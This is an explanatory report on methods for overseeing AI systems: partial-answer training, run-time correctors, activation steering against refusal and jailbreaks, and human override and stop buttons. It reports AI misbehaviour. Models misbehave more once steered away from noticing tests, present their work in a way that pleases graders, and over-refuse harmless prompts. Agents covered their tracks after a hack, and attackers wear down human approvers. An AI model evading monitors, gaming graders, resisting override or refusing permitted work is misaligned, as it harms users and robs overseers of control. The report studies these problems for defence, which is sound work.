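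One example is a request for the battery, wiring and current needed to set off a firework material from a distance. An older model, o3, answered fully when the question resembled an engineering exercise but refused when the user asked for the same facts slightly more bluntly. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications, explained that they could enable harm, and offered safety standards and a circuit template without numbers.

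During training, each answer received a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward was *h* × *s*. A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. If a bare refusal has *h* = 0.1 and a safe partial answer has *h* = 0.6, both with *s* = 1, the partial answer gets six times the reward. But this formula doesn't strictly enforce safety. A complete answer that breaks the rules slightly, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7, gets a higher reward than the safe partial answer.

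In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the answers from the new method safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The remaining failures also tended to be milder. Among unsafe answers to questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the training method may not explain all of that gap.

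These results favor partial answers over refusals, but they don't show whether a run-time corrector would do better, because Ji and colleagues used different prompts and judges. Training has a practical advantage because one model writes the whole answer. A corrector is easier to change when the rules change, and the provider can keep the original answer for comparison.

"Partial answer" can also mean something less honest than GPT-5's reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate several kinds of response, including partial answers that were deliberately vague and did not mention that anything was missing. The researchers call this an "illusion of compliance". These answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, which may be partly because people didn't notice the refusal.

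Later researchers classify such answers more strictly. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructs human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) separates answers that give part of the requested content from those that substitute something else, such as general information. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives, so the user can tell that the original request went unanswered.

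### A short deletion that misleads

The problem also arises with run-time edits. Suppose a guest who is arriving on Sunday asks a hotel's chatbot how to get there from the station. The model drafts:

> You can take bus 12 from the station toward the harbor and get off at the sixth stop, across the road from the hotel. The ride takes about 15 minutes. No buses run on Sundays, but you can call our porter (555-0142) for a lift.

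The number belongs to the porter's private phone, and a filter has to remove it. The table compares three ways to do this, using the edit-distance part of Gao and colleagues' formula.

| Edit to the last sentence | Share preserved | What the guest learns |
|---|---|---|
| Remove only the number | 95% | No buses run, and the porter can help, but there is no number |
| Delete the sentence | 68% | Take the bus |
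| "No buses run on Sundays. Our porter can give you a lift, but this answer leaves out the porter's number because it is private. Please ask the front desk." | At most 59% | No buses run, why the number is missing, and whom to ask |

Deleting the sentence removes the warning about the buses. The two remaining sentences are accurate and read like a complete answer, so the guest waits for a bus that never comes. The longest edit preserves the least text but keeps the warning. Removing only the number also keeps the warning, but the guest may think the chatbot forgot to include the number.

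The misleading edit falls between the other two on the scale, so no limit on edit distance would exclude it while allowing both. Human raters would probably notice the problem if they knew which day the guest was traveling and could compare the edit with the draft, but the guest doesn't have the draft.

An overseer can reduce this risk by checking what the rest of the answer depends on before cutting anything. If the cut removes a condition, an exception or a warning, the overseer should restate it or mark the gap. A marked gap reveals that the overseer withheld something, which may matter if the information is dangerous and the user is looking for it. In the hotel example, revealing that the porter has a private phone does no harm.

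### Whose statement a rewritten answer is

After constitutional training, the revised style is the model's own in the sense that it writes that way without help. With run-time rewriting, the first model still gives the original answer and another model edits it. Someone who chooses GPT-4 and receives Aligner's version is reading a much smaller model's revision under GPT-4's name. If the edit changes a recommendation, the user may wrongly attribute the new recommendation to GPT-4.

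The company that runs both models is the best candidate for author, because it chose the corrector, set its rules and decided to send the result. Neither model can take responsibility for the combined answer, and the company shouldn't be able to blame the first model for a sentence that the corrector added.

The ambiguity also causes trouble later in a conversation. Suppose the hotel's filter deletes the Sunday warning and the guest then asks, "Are you sure about the bus?" If the prompt contains the model's original draft, the model may refer to a porter the guest has never heard of. If the prompt contains the edited version, the model will treat the bus advice as its own earlier answer and may defend it.

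For agents, the main concern is keeping an accurate record. If a log contains only corrected thoughts, an investigator would credit the agent with the corrector's caution and would not learn that the agent had been about to publish the mocking bulletin. Keeping the original thought next to the correction avoids this.

The same question matters more when a model edits a person's writing, because the edit can misstate that person's view. Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, some with access to a language model. Those who relied on it heavily felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without it did. But they were about as satisfied with the result, so people can be satisfied with a rewriting tool even when the text doesn't sound like them.

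## Steering a model's internal activations

A corrector works on a finished draft, but an overseer with access to the model's activations can act earlier, by adding a steering vector while the model computes its answer. The vector can be tiny compared with the activations, and researchers have found several ways to make it smaller or add it less often. But a small change in activations doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. The measured side effects range from almost none to refusing most harmless questions that resemble a harmful one.

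### Making a steering vector

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's activations into new ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer's activation for a token is a list of 4,096 numbers. Such a list can also represent a direction in 4,096-dimensional space, and some directions correspond to recognizable tendencies, such as refusing.

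Developers usually find these directions by contrasting two sets of examples. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, combined 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of agreements ("Sure! Let me"), which gave them 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the activations at the openings and extracted the direction in which these varied most. A simpler and very common recipe subtracts one average from the other:

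*v* = (average activation over refusals) − (average activation over agreements)

The model then runs as usual, except that at a chosen layer the developer replaces the activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

The number *α* sets the strength and sign of the steering. A positive *α* makes refusal more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero has no effect. Lee and colleagues note that weak steering may do nothing, while strong steering can make the text incoherent. Methods also differ in how much data they use and where they add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one early method uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token, while a later one averages over many pairs and adds the vector at every token the model generates.

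A value of *α* means little without the length of *v*. Some researchers keep whatever length the subtraction produces. Anthropic instead scales its vectors so that a strength of 1 equals the average length of an activation in the model's middle layer.

The vector also captures everything else that differs between the two sets. If the refusals in a multiple-choice dataset were always option A, *v* would partly represent the letter A, so *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomizes which letter goes with which answer. Other unwanted differences are harder to remove. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a vector that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, and warns that the vector may also make the model friendlier and more conversational.

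### Steering only when a condition is met

Adding a refusal vector to a model's activations on every prompt can block jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), but it can also make the model refuse harmless questions. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *AlphaSteer*. Every jailbreak in their test failed, but on a set of harmless questions that test for overcaution, the share the model answered fell from 92.4% to 4.0%.

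Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, adds the vector only when the prompt meets a condition. It uses a second vector, *c*, which they made by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones:

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*s*) *αv*

Here *s* measures how closely the activation lines up with *c*, and *f*(*s*) is 1 if *s* is on the harmful side of a threshold and 0 otherwise. On one open model, Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Results on other models were similar.

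The condition is a classifier, so it can produce false positives. Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three models, and all three scored zero on two sets of math problems. They attribute this to the condition, which apparently classified the problems as malicious. Lee and colleagues could not have noticed such a failure, because they drew their harmless test prompts from the same dataset as the harmless examples used to build the condition. Still, Sheng and colleagues were comparing CAST with their own method, and the threshold they chose may have contributed to the zero scores. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tuned CAST on separate validation data and found that it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, by only 0.07 percentage points.

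Other designs limit how strongly they steer as well as how often. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to check whether a prompt concerns shutdown. If it does, the system tries up to five strengths and keeps the smallest one that changes the response as required. *GAPS* (2026) individually selects which numbers in the activation to change at each step.

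### Capping an activation

Capping works without a separate classifier. The developer sets a limit on how far the activation may go in one direction, and changes it only when it crosses the limit. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies this to a direction that runs from other characters a model can play toward its default persona, a helpful assistant. If *v* has length 1 and *τ* is the lowest acceptable value, then

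*h*′ = *h* − min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0) *v*

If *h*·*v* is at least *τ*, the formula changes nothing. Otherwise it raises *h*·*v* to exactly *τ* without changing the components of *h* perpendicular to *v*. This is the projection formula for safety filters, applied to an activation instead of a drone's velocity.

The researchers tested capping on two open models, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, with jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings using the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

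They also replayed a conversation in which a user came to believe that Qwen was conscious. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, whose family was worried, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With the cap, it hedged and encouraged healthier behavior.

This cap probably changes many ordinary answers. The best value of *τ* was close to the average for the assistant persona, so a sizable share of normal responses would fall below it and be pushed slightly. Requests for a particular literary voice also moved the models away from the assistant persona, so a cap might make requested fiction blander. None of the four tests would have detected this.

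### The smallest change that removes a concept

An overseer can also try to remove a concept from the activations altogether instead of limiting a direction. *LEACE* (2023) edits the activations so that no linear classifier, meaning one that adds up weighted activations, can detect the concept. This holds exactly when the average activation is the same with and without the concept. Many edits achieve this, including replacing every activation with zero, so LEACE picks the linear edit with the smallest average squared change.

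For a single yes-or-no concept, the general formula reduces to

*r*(*h*) = *h* − [*σ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*) / (*σ*ᵀ*Σ*⁻¹*σ*)] *σ*

where *μ* is the average activation, *Σ* describes how the activation's numbers vary together, and *σ* describes how each of them varies with the concept.

An example in the paper's appendix uses activations of only two numbers. The first is 1 for technical prompts and −1 for everyday ones. The second equals the first plus 1 if the prompt is harmful, or minus 1 if it is harmless. All four kinds of prompt are equally common, so the average harmful activation is (0, 1) and the average harmless one is (0, −1). The vector from harmful to harmless is therefore (0, −2). The table shows the results of several edits to these activations.

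| Prompt | Original | Add (0, −2) to all | Add (0, −2) to harmful ones | Cap second number at 0 | Set second number to 0 | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, harmful | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Technical, harmless | (1, 0) | (1, −2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Everyday, harmful | (−1, 0) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
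| Everyday, harmless | (−1, −2) | (−1, −4) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Setting the second number to zero removes the concept, but also discards its information about whether the prompt is technical. LEACE uses the first number to restore that information, which halves the average change. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting the steering direction gives the same result as LEACE when the activations vary equally in all directions, which they don't here.

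LEACE and the cap make the same average change, but the cap changes only one of the four activations. It misses harmful everyday prompts because they have the same second number as harmless technical prompts. LEACE changes all four activations, and afterwards harmful and harmless prompts look identical.

This makes erasure a poor way to stop harmful answers, since a model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones can't refuse only the harmful ones. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about toxic language and warns that erasing the concept could make a model's text more toxic. Erasure makes more sense for something the model should ignore. When researchers used LEACE to remove gender from the activations of BERT, an older model, on short biographies, a classifier's accuracy at predicting people's professions fell only from 79.3%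 to 77.3%. The gap between men and women in how often it identified the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But after the researchers refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, so erasure did not remove everything a later step could use.

Singh and colleagues look for the smallest linear edit that changes only the harmful activations and makes their average match the harmless average. That edit adds the difference between the two averages, as in the table's column that adds (0, −2) only to harmful prompts. This result formally justifies the usual steering vector. In the example, the edit moves each harmful activation exactly onto its harmless counterpart because both groups are spread out in the same way. If the spreads differ, the edit matches only the averages, so Singh and colleagues also derive one that matches the spreads as well. Both edits require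 the overseer to determine first which prompts are harmful.

### Using directions that ordinary prompts leave free

Sheng and colleagues' method, AlphaSteer, tries to make the push disappear on ordinary prompts without a threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation:

*h*′ = *h* + *λ*Δ*h*

Here *λ* is the strength and Δ is a grid of learned numbers. AlphaSteer builds Δ in two steps:

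1. It collects activations from many ordinary prompts and finds the directions they don't use. It then restricts Δ to respond only to these directions, so that Δ*h* is zero for every prompt in the collection.
2. Within that restriction, it fits Δ so that Δ*h* is close to the refusal vector for malicious prompts.

In the table above, the two harmless activations cover the whole plane, so AlphaSteer would have no direction left to use. A real model has thousands of dimensions, but even there few directions may be completely unused. AlphaSteer therefore treats the least-used directions as if they were unused, which makes the push on ordinary prompts nearly zero instead of exactly zero.

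In Sheng and colleagues' own tests, their method raised the share of jailbreaks that Llama 3.1 8B resisted from 48.0% to 91.9%, while the model's average score on four tests of usefulness hardly changed. On two other models, usefulness fell by less than 2 points.

Canesse and colleagues, however, found that AlphaSteer reduced MMLU accuracy by about 10 points on both Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. One possible reason is that the restriction protects only prompts like those collected for AlphaSteer. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) also points out that Δ contains so many learned numbers that it can overfit when data are scarce. For Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's Δ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million.

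### Side effects on similar prompts

A test of general knowledge can miss the damage that steering does on prompts similar to its target. Canesse and colleagues therefore collected harmful requests that particular models had answered, 50 for each model. For each request, they generated 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and 10 harmless neighbors. Five neighbors had the same structure as the original and five reused its alarming words. With a good override, the model would refuse all the harmful prompts and answer all the harmless neighbors.

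| Method on Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbors not refused | Change in MMLU accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.20 |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.07 |
| AdaSteer, which varies the strength | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.81 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.50 |

CAST had a negligible effect on MMLU scores but made the model refuse about a quarter more of the harmless neighbors. AlphaSteer's errors on this model came mostly from the structure of the request, not from alarming words. The results also varied greatly by model. Gemma 3 4B refused more than 70% of the neighbors when the refusal vector was applied to every prompt. With AdaSteer, it refused slightly more of the harmful prompts but only 13.3% of the neighbors.

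The neighbors are deliberately difficult, so these figures would overstate the rate of false refusals in everyday use. But the score measures only refusals. A steered answer that is vague or wrong still counts as a success, so other side effects may have gone unmeasured.

### When a small change has a large effect

A small change to the activations can cause a large change in behavior, although most of these methods assume it won't. Suppose a model is about to begin its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry", its activation consists of two numbers, and the score for "Sure" exceeds the score for "Sorry" by 10 times the second number. If that number is 0.1, the difference is 1, and the probability of "Sure" is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), or 73%. Adding (0, −0.2) to the activation reduces the probability to 27%, and the rest of the answer usually follows from the first word. Adding (5, 0) instead, a change 25 times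 as large, leaves the probability at 73%.

More generally, if *g* describes how sensitive the score difference is to each activation, a small push changes that difference by about *α*(*g*·*v*). The direction of *v* relative to *g* therefore matters as much as the length of *v*.

LEACE avoids part of this problem. Which correction a car's safety filter makes depends on how the designer weighs steering against braking, but the LEACE edit is the smallest under every fixed weighting of the activations. However, a network's sensitivity to such edits varies from prompt to prompt, and an edit with a small average effect can still reverse a close decision.

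Experiments in the LEACE paper support a limited version of the assumption. The researchers removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B, then measured how well the model predicted text, in bits per byte (lower is better).

| Edit | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Removing the same number of random directions | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL, an older method that makes larger edits | 3.24 |

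Of the two edits that removed the concept, the smaller one did much less damage. Yet the number of directions removed was no guide, since removing random ones made no measurable difference. (The random directions may also have carried less of the activation.)

Correlated concepts add to the side effects. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if the directions for concepts A and B have a cosine similarity of *ρ*, deleting B's direction shrinks A's to √(1 − *ρ*²) of its original length, or 80% when *ρ* is 0.6. A different linear edit can remove B and preserve A completely, but it may have to amplify other activations by a factor of 1/√(1 − *ρ*²), which is 1.25 when *ρ* is 0.6 and about 7 when it is 0.99. The LEACE researchers also found that their edits made activations grow out of control at some layers. They fixed this by mixing in a standard projection, which can't increase an activation's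 length.

Anthropic's system card gives evidence from a much more capable model, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. In some coding exercises used for training, its activations often represented that a grader would judge its work. To test whether this affected its behavior, Anthropic compared activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with those on similar sentences that mentioned grading, and used the difference to steer the model away from representing grading. The model then less often presented minor choices as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed instructions. It also earned less reward in these exercises.

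Anthropic reports that steering mainly affected how the model presented its work and had less effect on the code. It did not measure those effects, and it used a version that differed from the final model in important ways. The purpose was to find out what awareness of grading does, so the change in communication was the finding, but it would have been a side effect for an overseer who only wanted to suppress that awareness.

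A second experiment used vectors related to awareness of being tested, each at a strength of 0.01 (1% of a typical activation's length), and the text remained fluent. Steering against one of these vectors made Mythos 5 less likely to say that it might be in a test and more likely to misbehave, for example by accepting authorization it could not verify. In the transcripts with the largest effects, the model often identified a concern in its reasoning but went ahead anyway.

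Anthropic also steered with five unrelated vectors, including one that contrasted a train arriving with a train leaving. Some of them shifted the misbehavior score by a comparable amount. A push of 1% can therefore affect a model's conduct even if its direction is unrelated to conduct, possibly because Anthropic applied the push at every layer. So an overseer can't attribute a change in behavior to the intended concept without testing unrelated vectors of the same size. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of equal length for this purpose.

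### Whether a model can notice

A steered model gets no message about the intervention, unlike a blocked agent, which receives a refusal. Users can't tell from an answer that steering took place. The model might still be able to detect it, for example if its own answer keeps returning to an irrelevant subject.

*Steering Awareness* (2025) studies the harder problem of whether a model can detect steering from within. The experiments add a vector for a concept at the last token of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers. The model hasn't written anything yet, so it can't detect the steering from strange text in its own output. Each vector is the activation for a request to talk about the concept, minus the average activation for 152 neutral words.

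Differences in steering strength complicate tests of whether a model can detect steering. Because these vectors keep their original lengths, the same *α* steers the model more strongly for some concepts than for others, and a model that detects the strongest steering may miss weaker steering. A test also has to measure how often the model reports steering when there isn't any, because a model that always answered yes would detect every case.

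A model may detect steering without mentioning it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of graders showed up mainly in its activations and almost never in its text. Steering can also suppress the comments an overseer would look for, as when it made Mythos 5 less likely to mention being tested. Asking a model whether it is being steered is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without the steering vector.

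## Human override: adjusting, rejecting and stopping

Shields and steering vectors follow rules fixed in advance, but a person can also override an AI system case by case, using information that its designers didn't think to include. People's corrections often make the output worse. The evidence suggests that people should correct less often rather than make smaller corrections, because the corrections worth making are often large.

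Suppose an AI agent orders stock for a chain of shops and proposes buying 1,000 umbrellas. The manager in charge has four ways to override it:

- **Adjusting:** the manager changes the order to 1,300, and the agent places it.
- **Rejecting:** the manager refuses the order, and the agent has to propose another.
- **Taking over:** the manager does the rest of the week's ordering by hand.
- **Stopping:** the manager shuts the agent down, and nobody orders anything.

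The manager can reject the order just by recognizing that the number is bad, but needs a better number to adjust it well. Taking over requires the time and skill to do the agent's job. Stopping the agent takes the least knowledge, so it is often the only option for someone who can see that something is wrong but not what. Stopping can also leave work half done. For example, the shops have no supplier if the agent has canceled one and not yet signed up the next.

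### What European law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes human override a design requirement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

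- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The first item covers rejecting and adjusting an output, as well as reversing one that has already taken effect. For example, an employer can reconsider an applicant the system screened out, but this helps only if the job is still open. Article 14 doesn't explicitly mention taking over, although a person who decides not to use the system may have to do the work another way. The requirement that the system halt in a safe state deals with the half-finished order.

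These powers are of little use to someone who can't tell when to use them, so Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require each override to be small. For example, a recruiter who distrusts a ranking of applicants may ignore the whole ranking instead of moving one name.

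Nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Either reviewer can therefore block a match alone. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones. If their errors are independent, together they confirm only 1% of false matches but reject almost 10% of true ones. If both trust the machine too much, their errors will coincide and the second check will add less protection.

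Providers don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for many stand-alone systems. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from a Slovenian regulator, confirms the new date. Leaseurope gives August 2, 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products, such as medical devices.

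### Making a stop button work

A stop button is more useful if it also allows smaller interventions and the agent can't disable it. Experts from companies, governments and universities discussed both features in Singapore in May 2026. The guidance that followed defines interruptibility as people's ability to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with controls the agent can't tamper with.

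Under the guidance, developers should place the controls outside the agent's own reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. They should let people redirect an agent without ending the whole task, and provide increasingly strong measures, from slowing the agent down and pausing it to isolating and terminating it. The organization using the agent decides which problems trigger which measure, in proportion to their severity. Whoever controls the computing environment is responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary.

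IBM's version of this series, which it calls a containment ladder, starts by limiting how often the agent can call its tools. It then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and in critical cases it activates a kill switch from which the agent can't recover. If the ordering agent suddenly placed hundreds of orders, limiting its tool calls would give the manager time to find out whether a storm was coming or the agent had malfunctioned.

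Undoing an agent's work is harder than stopping the agent because its actions depend on each other. If the agent canceled with supplier A, placed an order with supplier B and promised customers a delivery date, canceling only the order with B would leave a promise that couldn't be kept. Google Cloud has proposed grouping such actions so that a person can reverse them together. This works for database entries and unshipped orders, but not for an email that a customer has already read.

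Microsoft is trying to make its models cooperate when people override them. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the company's draft would require its AI never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways people can understand, and to treat any violation of the code as a failure. Under this last rule, an ordering agent that got around the manager's rejection would have failed even if the umbrellas it ordered sold out.

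Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes a 37-page draft code meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft published the draft on September 14, 2026, and asked for public comments over six weeks. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would then use the code to train its models.

Training a model to stop when asked and giving it an external switch protect against different failures. The training may not work in situations the developer didn't foresee, whereas the switch works regardless of what the model has learned. But the switch controls only the processes connected to it. If the ordering agent has passed a job to a supplier's agent, the shop's switch won't stop the supplier's agent.

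Both also depend on somebody noticing the problem, and nobody will press a stop button if the records look normal. Suleyman called for urgency after a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 and at times tried to cover their tracks.

A model that never resists correction will also accept mistaken corrections, so the more reliably it obeys, the more the outcome depends on the judgment of the person correcting it.

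### Small adjustments to company forecasts

Some of the best evidence on this judgment comes from companies that forecast demand for their products. Software produces a statistical forecast, and a planner can change it before the company acts on it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies. Planners adjusted 75% of them. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy. Small ones did not materially improve it and sometimes made it worse, although the planners usually thought they had good reasons for their changes.

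Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found the same pattern by adjustment size. Upward adjustments improved accuracy much less often than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales. A later article, *Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011), adds that most adjustments were small and wasted managers' time. All three publications appear to describe the same four companies, so they amount to one large study.

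A little algebra shows how a small adjustment can do harm. Let *e* be actual sales minus the software's forecast, and let *d* be the planner's adjustment. The squared error is *e*² before the adjustment and (*e* − *d*)² after it, so the average squared error changes by

average of *d*² − 2 × average of *ed*

The second term measures how well the planner's changes match the software's errors. If the planner has no useful information and the software's errors average zero, that term is zero and the adjustments only add error. Moving forecasts up or down at random by 20 units adds 400 to the average squared error, while moving them by 300 adds 90,000. So if the large adjustments had also been guesses, they should have done far more damage than the small ones. Since they tended to help, the planners probably made them when they knew something the software didn't, such as the date of a promotion.

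Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 umbrellas, and the manager knows that a promotion will raise them to 1,300. If company policy limits adjustments to 5%, the manager can order only 1,050, and the shops will run out. The same policy allows a pointless change from 1,000 to 1,020. A limit on the size of corrections would therefore block many useful ones and permit the harmful ones.

A better policy for these companies would be to change the forecast only when there is a specific reason to, and by as much as that reason justifies. This is closer to Todorov and Jordan's original principle of correcting only what interferes with the task. Simply telling planners to make bigger changes wouldn't work, because the benefit came from what they knew.

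### Why a small adjustment can still be worth allowing

Small adjustments may also make people willing to use the system at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' scores on a standardized test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on those of an imperfect statistical model. They chose the model much more often if they could modify its predictions, and they predicted more accurately as a result.

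In one experiment, three groups of participants could adjust the model's predictions by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentile points. The limit made little difference to whether they chose to use the model. About 70% of each group did, compared with roughly half of those who couldn't adjust its predictions.

This is compatible with the findings on company forecasts because the alternative to adjusting the model was different in the two settings. The companies already had the software's forecast, so a pointless adjustment could only make it worse. In the experiments, people who rejected the model fell back on their own, less accurate predictions. Suppose the model is off by 10 points on average, people alone by 15, and people who adjust the model by 11. If 40% accept a model they can't change, the average error is 13 points. If 70% accept one they can change, it is 12.2, even though their changes make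 the model's predictions slightly worse on average.

However, someone who can move a prediction by only 2 points can barely correct an error of 40. If people are about equally satisfied with a limit of 2 points and a limit of 10, their satisfaction is poor evidence that they have enough control. A company could offer a token adjustment, see acceptance rise, and leave its users unable to correct a serious error.

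### Judges who override risk scores

In many American courts, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial receives a score that predicts the risk of misconduct, such as failing to appear. The judge can override the release recommendation based on that score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges in the study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made override decisions that were no better than random.

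The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking recent events. A ban on overrides would probably have made the average decision more accurate, but it would also have removed the best judges' corrections. Accuracy here means predicting misconduct, and a judge may legitimately override the algorithm for other reasons, such as that the defendant cares for a small child.

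Overrides can also be unfair in ways that an average hides. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) studied Kentucky, where the law recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override this recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so their discretion reintroduced a disparity between people the score had treated alike.

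Evidence from child protection is more favorable to human judgment. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system display some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when an override required a supervisor's approval. They could also consult the caller's account and the family's records, which may explain how they noticed the errors.

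The useful overrides in all these settings probably helped because people had information the algorithm lacked, such as a planner's knowledge of a promotion or what hotline staff learned from speaking to the caller. Someone who sees only the same data as the algorithm has less to add to its estimate.

### Approving an agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents often lack both the information and the time to judge the agents' requests. An agent may ask for permission dozens of times in an hour, and each request may be a line of code whose effects depend on the previous twenty. Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, a sign of approval fatigue, in which people get used to clicking "approve" and stop reading the requests. When the U.S. government asked for advice on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both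 named approval fatigue as a central weakness of human oversight.

Attackers can exploit this fatigue. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that wear reviewers down with requests, or that describe a dangerous action in a harmless-looking summary.

One response is to ask for human approval less often. Microsoft proposes referring only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

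Showing users fewer requests could help them stop more dangerous actions, but most could still go through. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests in a session, 10 of them dangerous, and its user, like Anthropic's testers, refuses about 17% of dangerous requests early on and 5% after the fiftieth request. Nearly all the requests come that late, so the user would stop about 0.5 of the 10 on average. Now suppose a filter forwards only 40 requests, including 9 of the dangerous ones, and approves the rest. With a refusal rate of 17%, the user would stop about 1.5, three times as many, but more than 8 dangerous actions would still go through. Real users may be more careful than the testers. Even so, reducing fatigue isn't enough if a fresh reviewer misses most dangerous requests, so the filter would have to block the worst actions itself.

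People may also switch from approving each step to watching the work as a whole and intervening when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar and colleagues, 2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often to stop or redirect it, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

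This pattern doesn't prove that experienced users supervise better. They may give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often, or interrupt it for convenience instead of safety. But anyone who counted only refused permission requests would conclude that these users had stopped supervising the agent.

### Using a power rarely and having little power

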